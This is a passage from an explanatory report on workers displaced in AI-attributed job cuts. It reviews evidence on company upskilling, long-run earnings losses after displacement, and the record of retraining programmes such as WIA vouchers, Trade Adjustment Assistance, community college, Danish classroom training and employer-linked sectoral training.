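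The same firm can appear in both figures. For example, a bank could teach 50 analysts to use a chatbot and dismiss 50 clerks. Most of the firms were also training people to do their present jobs better rather than preparing them for new ones. Courses covered the basics of chatbots, writing better instructions for them, automating routine tasks and checking the results. Some firms hired consultants or ran formal workshops, while others relied on colleagues to share what they had learned.

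Workers report less training than the firms' answers might suggest. In a national survey in November 2025, only 15.9% of employed people said their employer offered any AI training, although 38% thought it important to have, according to the New York Fed's *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026). The two surveys are easier to reconcile when firms that don't use AI are counted too. Among service firms, 61% used AI and about a third of those were retraining workers because of it, so only about one service firm in five was doing so.

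The national survey also asked workers without such training how much pay they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered it. The average answer was 11.4% of salary, but about 61% would give up nothing, whereas Becker's theory would have workers pay for AI training through lower wages. People without a degree were willing to give up more than graduates but were among the least likely to have access to the training.

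### The case for company training

Employers can fairly object that layoff figures leave out the workers they retrain and keep. If DBS moves an assistant into a redesigned job on the same site, she doesn't appear as a layoff, a resignation or a new hire. A company that retrained 5,000 people and dismissed 500 would attract attention for the dismissals. An employer also has advantages over a public agency in retraining an employee, because it knows her work, can anticipate its own vacancies and can keep paying her while she learns. If she moves without a break in pay, she avoids the period of unemployment in which many displaced workers' prospects start to worsen.

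Independent research has found that company training can improve performance, at least in people's present jobs. For *The Effects of Training on Own and Co-worker Productivity*, Andries de Grip and Jan Sauermann (2012) randomly chose which agents at a telephone company's call centre in the Netherlands took a week-long course first. The course raised performance by about 10%.

But the experiment measured how well agents handled calls, not whether they kept their jobs. If a centre receives a fixed number of calls and every agent becomes 10% more productive, 91 agents can do the work that previously took 100. Upskilling protects all 100 only if the company finds them more work, which is why DBS's redesigned jobs matter more than its basic AI courses.

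To show that training prevents dismissals, a company would need to track everyone whose job it planned to cut or change substantially, including temporary staff, so that it did not count only the people who did well. For each person, it would record whether it offered training, whether they took it during paid hours, whether they finished, and their job and pay one and two years later. Government wage records could supply the pay of those who had left.

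An evaluation of retraining would also need a comparison group. When a company changes its departments one at a time, as DBS may have done with its 12 changes, it can compare retrained staff with those whose turn has not yet come. If Accenture scored employees to decide who had a viable path to retraining, it could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below. The two groups should have been almost equally able, so a large gap in their later pay would be good evidence of the value of staying and retraining.

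## How do displaced office workers fare?

Employers seldom publish what happens to the people they dismiss, so most of the evidence comes from government surveys and wage records. Every second January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a large sample of US households who has lost a job in the previous three calendar years. From the January 2026 survey, it estimated that 3.3 million people had lost a job they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. Another 4.1 million had lost jobs they had held for less time.

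Of the 3.3 million, 66.1% were working again, 18.3% were looking for work and 15.7% were doing neither. Some had lost their jobs a few weeks before the survey and others three years before.

| Long-tenured displaced workers | Working again, January 2024 | Working again, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Aged 65 and over | 34.4% | 38.6% |
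| Lost a management or professional job | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| Lost a sales or office job | 67.0% | 69.2% |

Age matters much more than occupation. The Bureau found little difference in re-employment rates between the main occupational groups in 2026, so office workers as a whole did about as well as factory workers or waiters.

Professional workers, including software developers, had more trouble finding work than the table indicates. The share of them still unemployed rose to 20.4%, from 9.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024).

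The share of displaced workers who said their employer had abolished their position or shift rose from 37.5% to 44.4%. Their number grew by roughly half a million, about two-thirds of the total increase in displacement. This category would usually include cuts attributed to AI, but also those from any other restructuring.

About 49% of people who went from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. If that share holds for all 1.6 million of them, about 780,000 had regained both full-time work and their old pay. That is just under a quarter of the 3.3 million, though the rest include people who retired or had only worked part-time.

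### What happens to pay in the long run

The survey compares a worker's new pay with her old pay. But if she had kept her job, she would probably have had pay rises, so a better test is what she would be earning now. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, estimated this from Pennsylvania's wage records, which covered every quarter from 1974 to 1986. They studied people who had been with one employer for at least six years and left when it was shrinking sharply, and compared them with similar people who stayed in their jobs. Their basic model divides a worker's pay in any quarter into four parts, plus random variation:

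pay = the worker's own usual level + the general trend + the effects of age and sex + δₖ

Here δₖ is the effect of having lost a job k quarters ago. A negative k means the job loss is still to come.

Six years after losing their jobs, these workers still earned 25% less than they would have otherwise, with little sign of recovery after the third year. For the billing clerk on $50,000, that would be $12,500 a year. The sample included only people with some earnings in every calendar year, so the loss came mostly from lower pay rather than long periods without work.

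Jacobson and colleagues also found that pay began to fall about three years before workers left their jobs, partly because temporary layoffs became more common. If they had used only the final year's pay as the baseline, their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller. In its survey, the Bureau asks only about pay in the lost job, so its 49% figure probably overstates the recovery.

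The 25% figure may be too high for many AI-attributed cuts. It applies to workers from firms whose employment had fallen at least 30% below its earlier peak, whereas Atlassian cut a tenth of its staff and Oracle about an eighth. Among people who left healthier firms, pay initially fell half as much and recovered within three to five years. But that group includes people who resigned to take better jobs, so these results understate the harm to those who were dismissed. Losses also varied by industry. Five years after being laid off, workers from finance and service firms were losing about $2,530 a year, in 1987 dollars, compared with $11,200 for workers from steel and other primary metals.

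Later studies mostly find somewhat smaller earnings losses. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* found a loss of 22% after four years for people who lost jobs in Ohio in the mid-2000s. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found a loss of 16% after five years for people displaced in Washington State during and just after the Great Recession.

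### Why the next job pays less

Washington State requires employers to report hours as well as pay, so Lachowska and colleagues could separate the effect of shorter hours from that of lower hourly wages. Shorter hours accounted for almost all of the lost earnings in the first year, but lower hourly pay accounted for about 70% after five years. A full-time job would therefore restore most of the earnings a displaced clerk loses in the first year, but less than a third of what the clerk is still losing after five years.

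The fall in displaced workers' hourly pay had three parts. About 17% came from moving to an employer that paid everyone less. This share is small because 70% of displaced workers moved to employers that were at least as generous as their old ones, yet still took a pay cut. Another 57% came from losing a good match, meaning a job that suited the worker's abilities or an employer that valued them unusually highly. The remaining 26% includes lost seniority, knowledge that was useful only at the old firm, and the suspicion a new employer may feel towards someone who was let go.

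A billing clerk who is laid off could lose the benefit of knowing her company's pricing rules and which customers always paid late, as well as her manager's trust in her to handle difficult accounts. A course can't directly replace these. Jacobson and colleagues found that even displaced workers who returned to the same narrow industry earned 18% to 20% less than expected. Service workers who moved to a different industry outside manufacturing earned 22% less than expected. That loss is only slightly larger, which is mildly encouraging for a clerk who has to leave the software industry.

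Missing skills also matter, and training is better suited to that problem. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skill requirements in online job advertisements to measure how much technology had changed each occupation. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills she lacks, so she moves to a lower-paying occupation that still uses the skills she has. This 45% can't be added to the shares from the Washington study, because the two studies divide up the loss differently. For example, a worker may fail to find a good match because she lacks a newly required skill.

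### When the whole occupation is shrinking

If AI can answer billing questions everywhere, a clerk who loses her job to it may also struggle to find similar work at other companies. But people in shrinking occupations have, on average, lost much less in earnings than people caught in mass layoffs. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 and compared those whose occupations later shrank by at least a quarter with similar workers in other occupations. The workers in shrinking occupations earned only 2% to 5% less in total over the period.

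Two 2026 studies found similar results in the United States and Norway. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues) followed more than 2.4 million people from the 2000 census to 2020. Those who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less in total, equivalent to one year's pay over 20 years, despite working slightly more quarters. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* found a loss of 4.7%.

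These losses are small largely because an occupation can shrink without many dismissals, as older workers retire and employers hire fewer replacements. The averages cover everyone who started in the occupation, including people who were never dismissed and people who left early for something better. Losses also varied widely between workers, and Swedes who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8% to 11%. Edin and colleagues estimate that, across declining occupations as a whole, unemployment accounted for about a third of lost working time and retraining for just under a tenth.

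Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels studied workers displaced by technology, using surveys that have followed more than 20,000 Americans through their careers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. They counted people as displaced by technology if they lost jobs in the occupations where technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. These people took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their initial pay cut was more than 3% larger. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

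The main reason was that many took lower-ranked jobs, which were more routine and required less analysis and less skill with people, because the technology that had removed their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable. If this happens with AI, a dismissed clerk might end up in work that is likely to be automated next. A recession widened the gap in time spent unemployed by about three weeks.

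Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other technology-displaced workers because they changed occupations more easily. Goldman's economists take this as a reason to worry less about new graduates, but the finding covers people who lost jobs, whereas AI seems to affect young people mainly by reducing hiring.

### Which exposed workers could cope with losing a job?

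Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to identify the occupations in which job loss would do most harm. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, on workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, how many jobs are near their homes, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. Savings means wealth that people can spend quickly, excluding homes, cars and businesses, minus unsecured debt such as credit-card balances.

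To measure how well skills transfer from one occupation, they compared its skills and activities with those of every other occupation j:

transferability = Σ eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sⱼ ÷ Σ eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

In this formula, sⱼ is the similarity of the two occupations, eⱼ is the number of people employed in occupation j, and gⱼ is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034. An occupation scores well if it resembles large, growing ones. Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, gave them equal weight and ranked the averages. A score of 14 means the average worker in an occupation is better placed than 14% of US workers.

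Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. According to Brookings, 86% of these 6.1 million are women.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
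| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 60% | 97 | 200,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |

Clerks and software staff are about equally exposed to generative AI, but clerks tend to have less in savings and skills that suit fewer growing occupations. Clerks also make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and small state capitals, where a dismissed university secretary may find few other large employers. Software workers cluster in places such as San Jose and Seattle. Brookings counts software developers among the exposed workers who are well placed to adapt, but computer programmers, a separate category in official statistics, rank only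 moderately. Manning and Aguirre attribute such middling scores to specialised skills or an older workforce.

The capacity score is a better guide to who can afford to be out of work than to who will regain their old pay. Of its four parts, savings has by far the strongest correlation with AI exposure, at 0.59 compared with 0.23 for transferable skills. Savings let a software tester search longer without missing the rent, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge there is little evidence that savings lead to a better-paid job. They also cite conflicting research on education, including one study in which graduates lost 20% of their wages after displacement and high-school dropouts only 3%.

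The ranking does not appear in the Bureau's re-employment rates either. People from sales and office jobs were re-employed at least as often as managers and professionals. One explanation is that a clerk with no savings has to take the first job she is offered, while a manager can wait for a good one. The clerk would be back in work but might not recover her old pay.

The scores also assume that other occupations remain open. Brookings warns that the scores are most useful when displacement is fairly isolated. A payroll clerk's skills transfer most easily to other clerical jobs, but the clerk can't move into those jobs if AI takes over several kinds of clerical work at once.

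### What nobody has yet measured

No known study follows people dismissed in AI-attributed cuts. The main research described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* combines measures of AI exposure or use with employment trends in whole occupations, so it can't show what happened to an individual support worker. Even *Too fast to adjust* (November 2026), which models AI displacement, takes its figures for workers' later earnings from the Bureau's January 2024 survey of displaced workers in general.

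That survey can't currently fill the gap because the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not list AI among the reasons people can give for losing a job. Adding it would be of limited help, since the sample would probably include very few people who chose it. Employers attributed about 72,000 announced cuts to AI from 2023 to 2025, equal to about 1% of the number of people displaced in those years (7.4 million). The 2024 sample contained 1,425 displaced workers aged 20 to 67, and 1% of that is about 14 people.

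State wage records are more promising. A researcher with access to Washington's records could look for long-serving Salesforce employees whose pay from the company stopped when its official layoff notices said their jobs would end. The researcher could then track their hours and hourly pay and compare these with those of similar people who kept their jobs elsewhere. Repeating this for many employers that cited AI, and many that cut jobs for other reasons, would show whether people dismissed in AI-attributed cuts do worse.

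The records would need some additions, because most states don't collect hours, and wage records generally don't give a worker's occupation or distinguish a dismissal from a resignation. Payroll companies such as ADP do record occupation. State records also omit anyone who moves to another state or becomes self-employed. In Pennsylvania, about 20% of the long-serving workers who left their employers never appeared in the state's records again. National earnings records, like those Barth and colleagues used, would cover many of the people who moved. Manning (2025) has also proposed that the Bureau publish quarterly figures on moves between occupations, which would show whether former clerks were moving to better or worse occupations, though not why they had left.

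Wage records could already show what people dismissed in 2025 were earning a year later. Five-year results, which matter more for judging lasting losses, can't exist before 2030.

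## Did earlier retraining programmes get displaced workers back to work?

Nobody has yet tracked the people dismissed in AI-attributed cuts, so the best guide to how retraining could affect them is its record with earlier displaced workers. Early results seemed poor. In *Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?*, Leigh (1990) reviewed nine programmes and trial projects, mostly American. Help with job search clearly raised employment and earnings at a low cost, but Leigh found no clear evidence that classroom courses or on-the-job training raised either.

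Some later studies found better results from training. Their results differ, often because they compare trainees with different groups of people or stop measuring at different times.

### A randomised trial of training vouchers

Between 2011 and 2013 the US Department of Labor enrolled jobseekers in a national trial of the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that WIOA replaced. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results for more than 35,000 people in 28 randomly chosen areas. A lottery put each person in one of three groups. The first could use only the basic, mostly self-service resources of a public job centre. The second could also get individual help from staff, such as skills assessments and career advice. The third could get all of this and a training voucher, worth $3,490 on average.

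In surveys covering 30 months, people who could get the individual help earned about $7,100, or 20%, more than those limited to basic services. Government earnings records, which cover 36 months and don't rely on memory, show a gain of about $3,300, or 7%. Even the smaller gain was more than the help cost.

Adding the voucher did not raise earnings further. The voucher group earned about $3,700 less than the advice-only group over 30 months according to the surveys, and about $1,500 less over 36 months according to the records. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Employment was almost equal in the last quarter of the records, at 70% and 71%.

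This result is weak evidence against training because the two groups' training rates differed by only nine percentage points. Half of the voucher group enrolled in a course, but so did 41% of the advice-only group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. Only 31% of the voucher group took WIA-funded training in the first 15 months, partly because many areas ran out of money. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $5,000 a year, nine extra trainees per hundred people would raise the group's average by just $450, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in earnings.

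In the third year, the voucher group earned $149 a quarter more than the advice-only group, according to the records. By the same arithmetic, if the extra trainees accounted for the whole difference, each gained about $6,600 a year, an excellent return on a $3,490 voucher. But the $149 difference could easily be due to chance, and in the last quarter of the survey the voucher group earned $191 less than the advice-only group. The trial therefore leaves open whether the courses worked well or did harm.

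This evidence is more useful for the narrower question of whether extra voucher money for job centres helped jobseekers at the time. Apparently it didn't help much. Only 41% of voucher-group members who trained for a particular occupation found a job in that occupation, and about one in five trainees left a course without finishing.

Few trial participants resembled a laid-off software developer. About 77% had no more than a high-school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. The results for dislocated workers, the programme's term for people who had lost stable jobs, are more relevant but even less certain. According to the earnings records, those offered vouchers earned $5,900 a quarter and those offered only advice earned $5,374, a difference that could again be chance. Mathematica also cites two earlier studies, by Heinrich and colleagues and by Andersson and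 colleagues, that compared WIA trainees with other programme users. In both, training eventually raised the earnings of low-income adults but made no difference to those of dislocated workers two or more years after they enrolled.

### Two answers about Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) let workers who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring train for two years, sometimes three, while drawing extended unemployment benefits. From 2001 to 2016, a typical recipient got about $7,500 a year for courses and $15,000 a year in benefits. This makes TAA a good test of whether long, well-funded retraining works for displaced workers.

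*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) found that TAA had not improved participants' employment or earnings by the fourth year. It compared participants from 26 states who had lost jobs in 2005 and 2006 with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants averaged 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks for the others, and 51% earned a credential, compared with 21%. But in the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked 33 weeks, compared with 35.

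Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by using the fact that chance could decide which of two similar groups of workers got TAA. Before workers could get it, a federal investigator had to decide whether trade had caused the layoffs at their plant. Supervisors assigned cases mainly according to who was free, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others did within the same industry.

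Hyman compared the later earnings of workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators, after allowing for investigators who specialised in particular industries. The effect of approval is then

effect of approval = difference in average earnings ÷ difference in the chance of approval

Suppose workers with lenient investigators were 20 percentage points more likely to get approval and later earned $1,000 a year more on average. If leniency affected earnings only through approval, then approval raised earnings by $1,000 ÷ 0.20, or $5,000 a year.

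Hyman studied records on about 300,000 displaced workers. Those whose petitions succeeded gave up roughly $10,000 in pay during training, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than those whose petitions failed. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and a third from higher pay. The annual gain shrank over time and disappeared by the tenth year.

### Why the two studies disagree

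The length of follow-up explains less of the difference between the two studies than it seems to. Schochet and colleagues followed participants for four years, and many spent much of the first two in class. But Hyman found the largest gains soon after training ended, so the two studies' results conflict even in the fourth year.

The recession is a better explanation. People who lost jobs in 2005 or 2006 and trained for two years finished as the economy was collapsing, while many in the comparison group they were matched with had gone back to work before the slump. Hyman's data run from 1990 to 2011 and include people who finished training when the economy was stronger.

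The choice of comparison group probably matters most. A machinist who finds a good job within three weeks has no reason to spend a year at college, so he stays in the comparison group and raises its average, even if he had the same age, schooling and past pay as someone who enrolled. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the results were more favourable to TAA. That comparison may be too generous, because it leaves out the people who found work fastest.

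In Hyman's data, the estimated effect of TAA depends heavily on the method. In a simple comparison, workers with approved petitions earned $964 a year less than workers with rejected ones. When Hyman instead used the chance assignment of investigators to estimate the effect, the result was a large gain. Approved workers tended to come from industries in deeper trouble, so they would probably have done worse than the others without TAA.

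The $50,000 figure may still be too high. It is an average for everyone covered by an approved petition, including those who never enrolled, and Schochet and colleagues estimated that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers took part. If 45% did and the rest gained nothing, participants gained an average of about $111,000 over ten years. That is about $11,000 a year for people who had averaged about $27,000 before the layoff, which is implausibly large for mostly vocational courses. A much smaller gain would still contradict the matched study. The investigator method is the more convincing of the two on whether TAA helped, but its estimate of the size of the gain is less convincing.

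Hyman's result also comes from a particular group of workers. The study left out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 a year, and the plants in the data were mainly stand-alone factories. The result depends on borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator could change the decision. Approval brought income as well as training, but Hyman credits the training, partly because the gains lasted in states with longer courses. Those states may have differed in other ways, however.

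The two studies reach very different conclusions about value for money. The matched evaluation put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). Hyman estimates a return to society of between zero and 9% a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the programme harm the economy.

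### How few workers TAA reached

Even a good programme can't offset job losses if most of the people who need it never enrol. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. According to Leibenluft, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for workers displaced by trade, covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

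One reason was the need to prove what caused each layoff. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received in about the first six years of the programme. Later rules set a 60-day limit for decisions, but Leibenluft reports that workers often still waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting TAA services. By then many had taken other work or run short of money. Proving the cause would be harder in a similar programme for AI, since it is usually easier to show that a factory moved to Mexico than that software replaced a billing clerk.

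TAA also excluded service workers until 2009. A billing clerk whose job moved to an overseas call centre in 2005 would not have qualified. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people who already had approval.

### Which courses led to new occupations

*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) linked the earnings records of workers displaced in Washington State in the first half of the 1990s to their community-college transcripts. It found that a year's worth of classes raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women.

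Earnings gains depended more on the subject studied than on the time spent. A year of technical vocational courses or academic maths and science raised men's earnings by about 14% and women's by about 29%. Less technical courses raised earnings little, if at all.

If the billing clerk loses a quarter of her $50,000 salary, as the long-serving workers in Pennsylvania did, she will earn $37,500. By these figures, an average year of classes would raise her pay to about $42,400, recovering roughly two-fifths of the loss, and a technical year would raise it to about $48,400. But if she gives up a year's pay at $37,500 to study full-time, she would need nearly eight years to earn it back after the average course and about three and a half after the technical one. College therefore makes much more financial sense at 35 than at 60.

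The workers in the transcript data chose whether to study and which courses to take, rather than being assigned at random. Jacobson and colleagues used each worker's earnings history to allow for differences between people who studied and people who didn't, but someone who signs up for a maths course may be better prepared, or more determined, than someone who avoids it. Differences between the students could therefore explain part of the earnings gap between technical and other courses.

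*What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2023) comes closer to separating the two, using a method much like Hyman's. Danish job centres assign unemployed people to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers send far more of their clients on courses than others. Being sent to classroom training raised employment by 25% two years after job loss. The gain came from people who completed their courses, and the training helped them change occupation. The gain was larger for people whose old work was exposed to offshoring. As with TAA, simply comparing trainees with other unemployed people made the courses look worse than they were.

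*Changing Tracks*, a second Danish study, by Humlum, Munch and Plato, followed workers who had to change occupation because they had lost physical abilities in accidents on the job. It compared workers whose vocational qualifications let them enter a bachelor's programme with workers who lacked such qualifications. Higher education moved injured workers off disability benefits and into full-time jobs, and those who retrained earned 25% more than they had before the accident.

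This is about the best result in research on adult retraining, and it passes the pay test that most programmes fail. But the workers moved from physical jobs into jobs that use mental skills, often building on their knowledge of their trade. An injured builder, for example, could become a construction manager. A dismissed office worker may need to move from mental work to physical work, and there is no reason to expect the same rise in pay. Denmark also supports adult students far more generously than most countries do, so more of them can afford to finish a degree.

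### Training built with employers

One weakness of the American voucher was that trainees guessed which jobs would be available. Sectoral programmes try to avoid this by choosing an industry that is hiring locally, asking its employers which skills they need, and teaching those skills along with general workplace skills. They also help trainees with problems such as childcare and introduce them to employers.

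In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed randomised trials of sectoral employment programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%. The gains lasted after training ended and came from getting people into better-paid industries and occupations, not just from getting more people into work.

The WorkAdvance trial enrolled about 2,500 low-income adults at four organisations in New York, Oklahoma and Ohio. Hendra, Schaberg and colleagues (2016) explain in *Two-Year Impacts of a Sectorial Training Program for Low-Income Individuals* that the programme was based on the idea that staff can give good advice only if they know a particular industry and its employers well. An adviser who talks to hospital managers every week will know which certificate they ask for, while a general job centre may send someone on a course that no local employer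 values.

These programmes also teach skills that workers can prove they have and use at other firms. Becker expected firms to neglect this kind of general training. Katz and colleagues think the gains come partly from teaching these skills and partly from removing barriers that keep people without the usual background out of well-paid industries.

It is much less clear that the results would carry over to laid-off professionals. The programmes in the review target low-wage workers, and a job that raises their pay may still pay less than a professional used to earn. A 34% rise would take a shop assistant from $20,000 a year to $26,800. That would be a great improvement for her, but the same salary would be a pay cut of nearly half for the billing clerk. The clerk might well do the new job better than the shop assistant, but the employer would pay them both the same wage for it.

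The second difficulty is that if a programme works by getting people into a better-paid industry they couldn't otherwise enter, it has less to offer an accountant or developer who already worked in one. These workers have the degree, the contacts and the workplace habits. They may lack one newly required skill that a short course might teach, but none of these trials shows how learning it would affect their pay.

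Screening also limits how widely the results apply. The programmes test applicants, often for basic skills and motivation, and hold the lottery among those who pass. Comparing lottery winners with losers is fair because both groups passed, but it doesn't measure what the training would do for applicants who failed. Laid-off professionals might pass such tests more easily than an older clerk who has done the same job for 25 years and doesn't want to leave it.

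Programmes also now need to choose industries more carefully. According to a list compiled by MDRC, the research organisation that ran WorkAdvance, Per Scholas trained people for IT jobs, Year Up for IT and financial operations, and Project QUEST for health care. Those choices suited the labour market of the 2000s and 2010s, but AI agents can do a growing share of entry-level IT and financial work. Employers may be the first to notice the change, so programmes have reason to work closely with them, but employers can also be wrong about how many people they will need in two years.

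Even so, there is a stronger case for employer-linked training than for a plain voucher. Several randomised trials support it, and it addresses the mismatch that left most WIA trainees working outside the occupation they had studied for. Leibenluft recommends it for workers displaced by AI, but warns that it is intensive, relatively expensive and useful only where employers are hiring. A reasonable next step would be to trial it with laid-off office staff and compare their new pay with their old salaries.

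The table sets the main results side by side. The dollar amounts cover different periods, and the percentages have different starting points.

| Programme and source | Design | Follow-up | Effect on work | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIA individual help, Mathematica Policy Research | Randomised | 30 to 36 months | Somewhat higher | $3,300 to $7,100 more in total |
| WIA voucher, added to that help, Mathematica Policy Research | Randomised, but small difference in training | 30 to 36 months | No clear effect | $1,500 to $3,700 less in total, possibly by chance |
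| TAA, Schochet and colleagues | Matched comparison | 4 years | About two weeks less in year four | $3,300 less in year four |
| TAA, Hyman | Lenient and strict investigators | 10 years | About 0.6 more quarters a year after training | $50,000 more in total, with no annual gain by year ten |
| Community college, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan | Earnings histories and transcripts | Several years | Not separated from earnings | 9% more for men and 13% for women per year of study |
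| Danish classroom training, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen | Differences between caseworkers | 2 years | 25% higher | Not the main result |
| Employer-linked training, Katz and colleagues | Randomised | Varies by trial | Not the main source of the gain | 12% to 34% more |

### When training pays off

The lock-in effect is economists' term for the early setback when people attend classes instead of looking for work. Card, Kluve and Weber measured it across more than 200 evaluations from many countries in *What Works?* (2018). On average, training raised the chance of having a job by only about 2 percentage points in the first year after a programme ended, and by 6 to 7 points after that. Help with job search raised it by about 1 or 2 points throughout.

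Training produces larger gains than job-search help but takes longer to do so, so it suits people whose occupation is disappearing better than those whose skills are still in demand. A public agency that judges programmes by how many people have jobs after six months will tend to choose job-search help for everyone.

The lock-in effect can't explain the WIA voucher's poor results, though. A typical trainee in that trial finished about eight months after entering it, which left more than two years for any benefit to appear in the records. The small difference in training between the groups is a better explanation.

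Card, Kluve and Weber also found that programmes were more likely to show gains during recessions. One likely reason is that people miss out on less work by studying when jobs are scarce. They may also finish just as employers start hiring again. The TAA participants of 2005 and 2006 instead started training when jobs were easier to find and finished as hiring fell.

It is hard to say which case the end of 2026 resembles. US unemployment is low, but so is hiring, so a laid-off office worker may give up less by studying than the unemployment rate suggests.

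These averages cover all kinds of unemployed people, and many of the underlying studies used matching, which has the faults seen in the TAA evaluation. The averages are a better guide to when gains appear than to what a particular course would do for a displaced professional.

### Crowding out

The gains described so far went to people in the programmes. Some may have come at the expense of other jobseekers, an effect economists call crowding out or displacement.

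An ordinary lottery for training places can't detect crowding out, where trainees take jobs that other jobseekers would have got, and may hide it. Suppose 2,000 jobseekers live in a city with 1,000 vacancies, and half of them win a place on a course. Without the course, 500 people in each group would find work. With it, 550 winners and 450 losers do. An evaluator who compares the groups will report that the course raised employment by ten percentage points. But it raised the winners' employment rate by only five points and lowered the losers' by the same amount, so total employment in the city didn't change.

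In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested whether helping some jobseekers in France made it harder for others to find work. They studied a programme in which private agencies helped young, educated jobseekers, and used two lotteries to assign the help. The first decided what share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second decided who in each market would get the offer. The researchers could then compare unhelped people in places where many others got help with similar people in places where nobody did. If the programme had no effect on the people it didn't help, the two groups would do equally well.

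One programme that offered help to jobseekers seems to have had very little net benefit. After eight months, jobseekers who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't, but part of that gain came at the others' expense. Their losses were greatest where jobs were scarce and where jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The gains also faded with time.

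AI-attributed cuts could create the conditions in which Crépon and colleagues found the most crowding out. If several employers in one city dismiss customer-support and accounts staff at the same time, many educated people will compete for few office jobs. Some of those crowded out could be new graduates, whom employers are already hiring less.

The French study doesn't settle the question for retraining, because the agencies taught people how to find jobs, not how to do new ones. Job-search coaching mostly changes who fills a vacancy. Retraining can also fill posts that would otherwise stay empty, or move people out of a crowded occupation and leave more openings for those who remain. Its effect on total jobs depends on whether the new occupation is short of workers, which is another reason to ask employers before choosing a course.

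Hyman offers some indirect evidence that retraining can do more than move workers ahead of other local applicants. In areas with high unemployment, workers with approved Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. If the programme had only helped them compete for local jobs, more of them would probably have stayed. But Hyman did not test what happened to other applicants in the places they moved to.

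## Can workers from AI-exposed jobs be retrained successfully?

Most of the people in those earlier evaluations were factory workers, low-paid adults or unemployed people in general. Two recent studies examine whether retraining helps people whose jobs computers could do, using records on WIOA participants that states send to the US Department of Labor. One found that trainees from exposed jobs went on to earn much more than similar people who got only job-search help. But the other concluded that WIOA rarely moves people into work that is safer from automation.

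### What trainees from exposed jobs earned

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) began with more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023. Benjamin Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance used differences between lenient and strict investigators to judge the program. The retraining paper couldn't use that method because its records don't identify the caseworkers who approve training, so it used matching.

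The researchers paired each trainee with someone who had gone to a public job centre for help finding work but had not trained. Both people had to have left the programme in the same year, and their old jobs had to be in the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. From the jobseekers who met these conditions, they chose the one most like the trainee in age, sex, race, education, location and use of public benefits.

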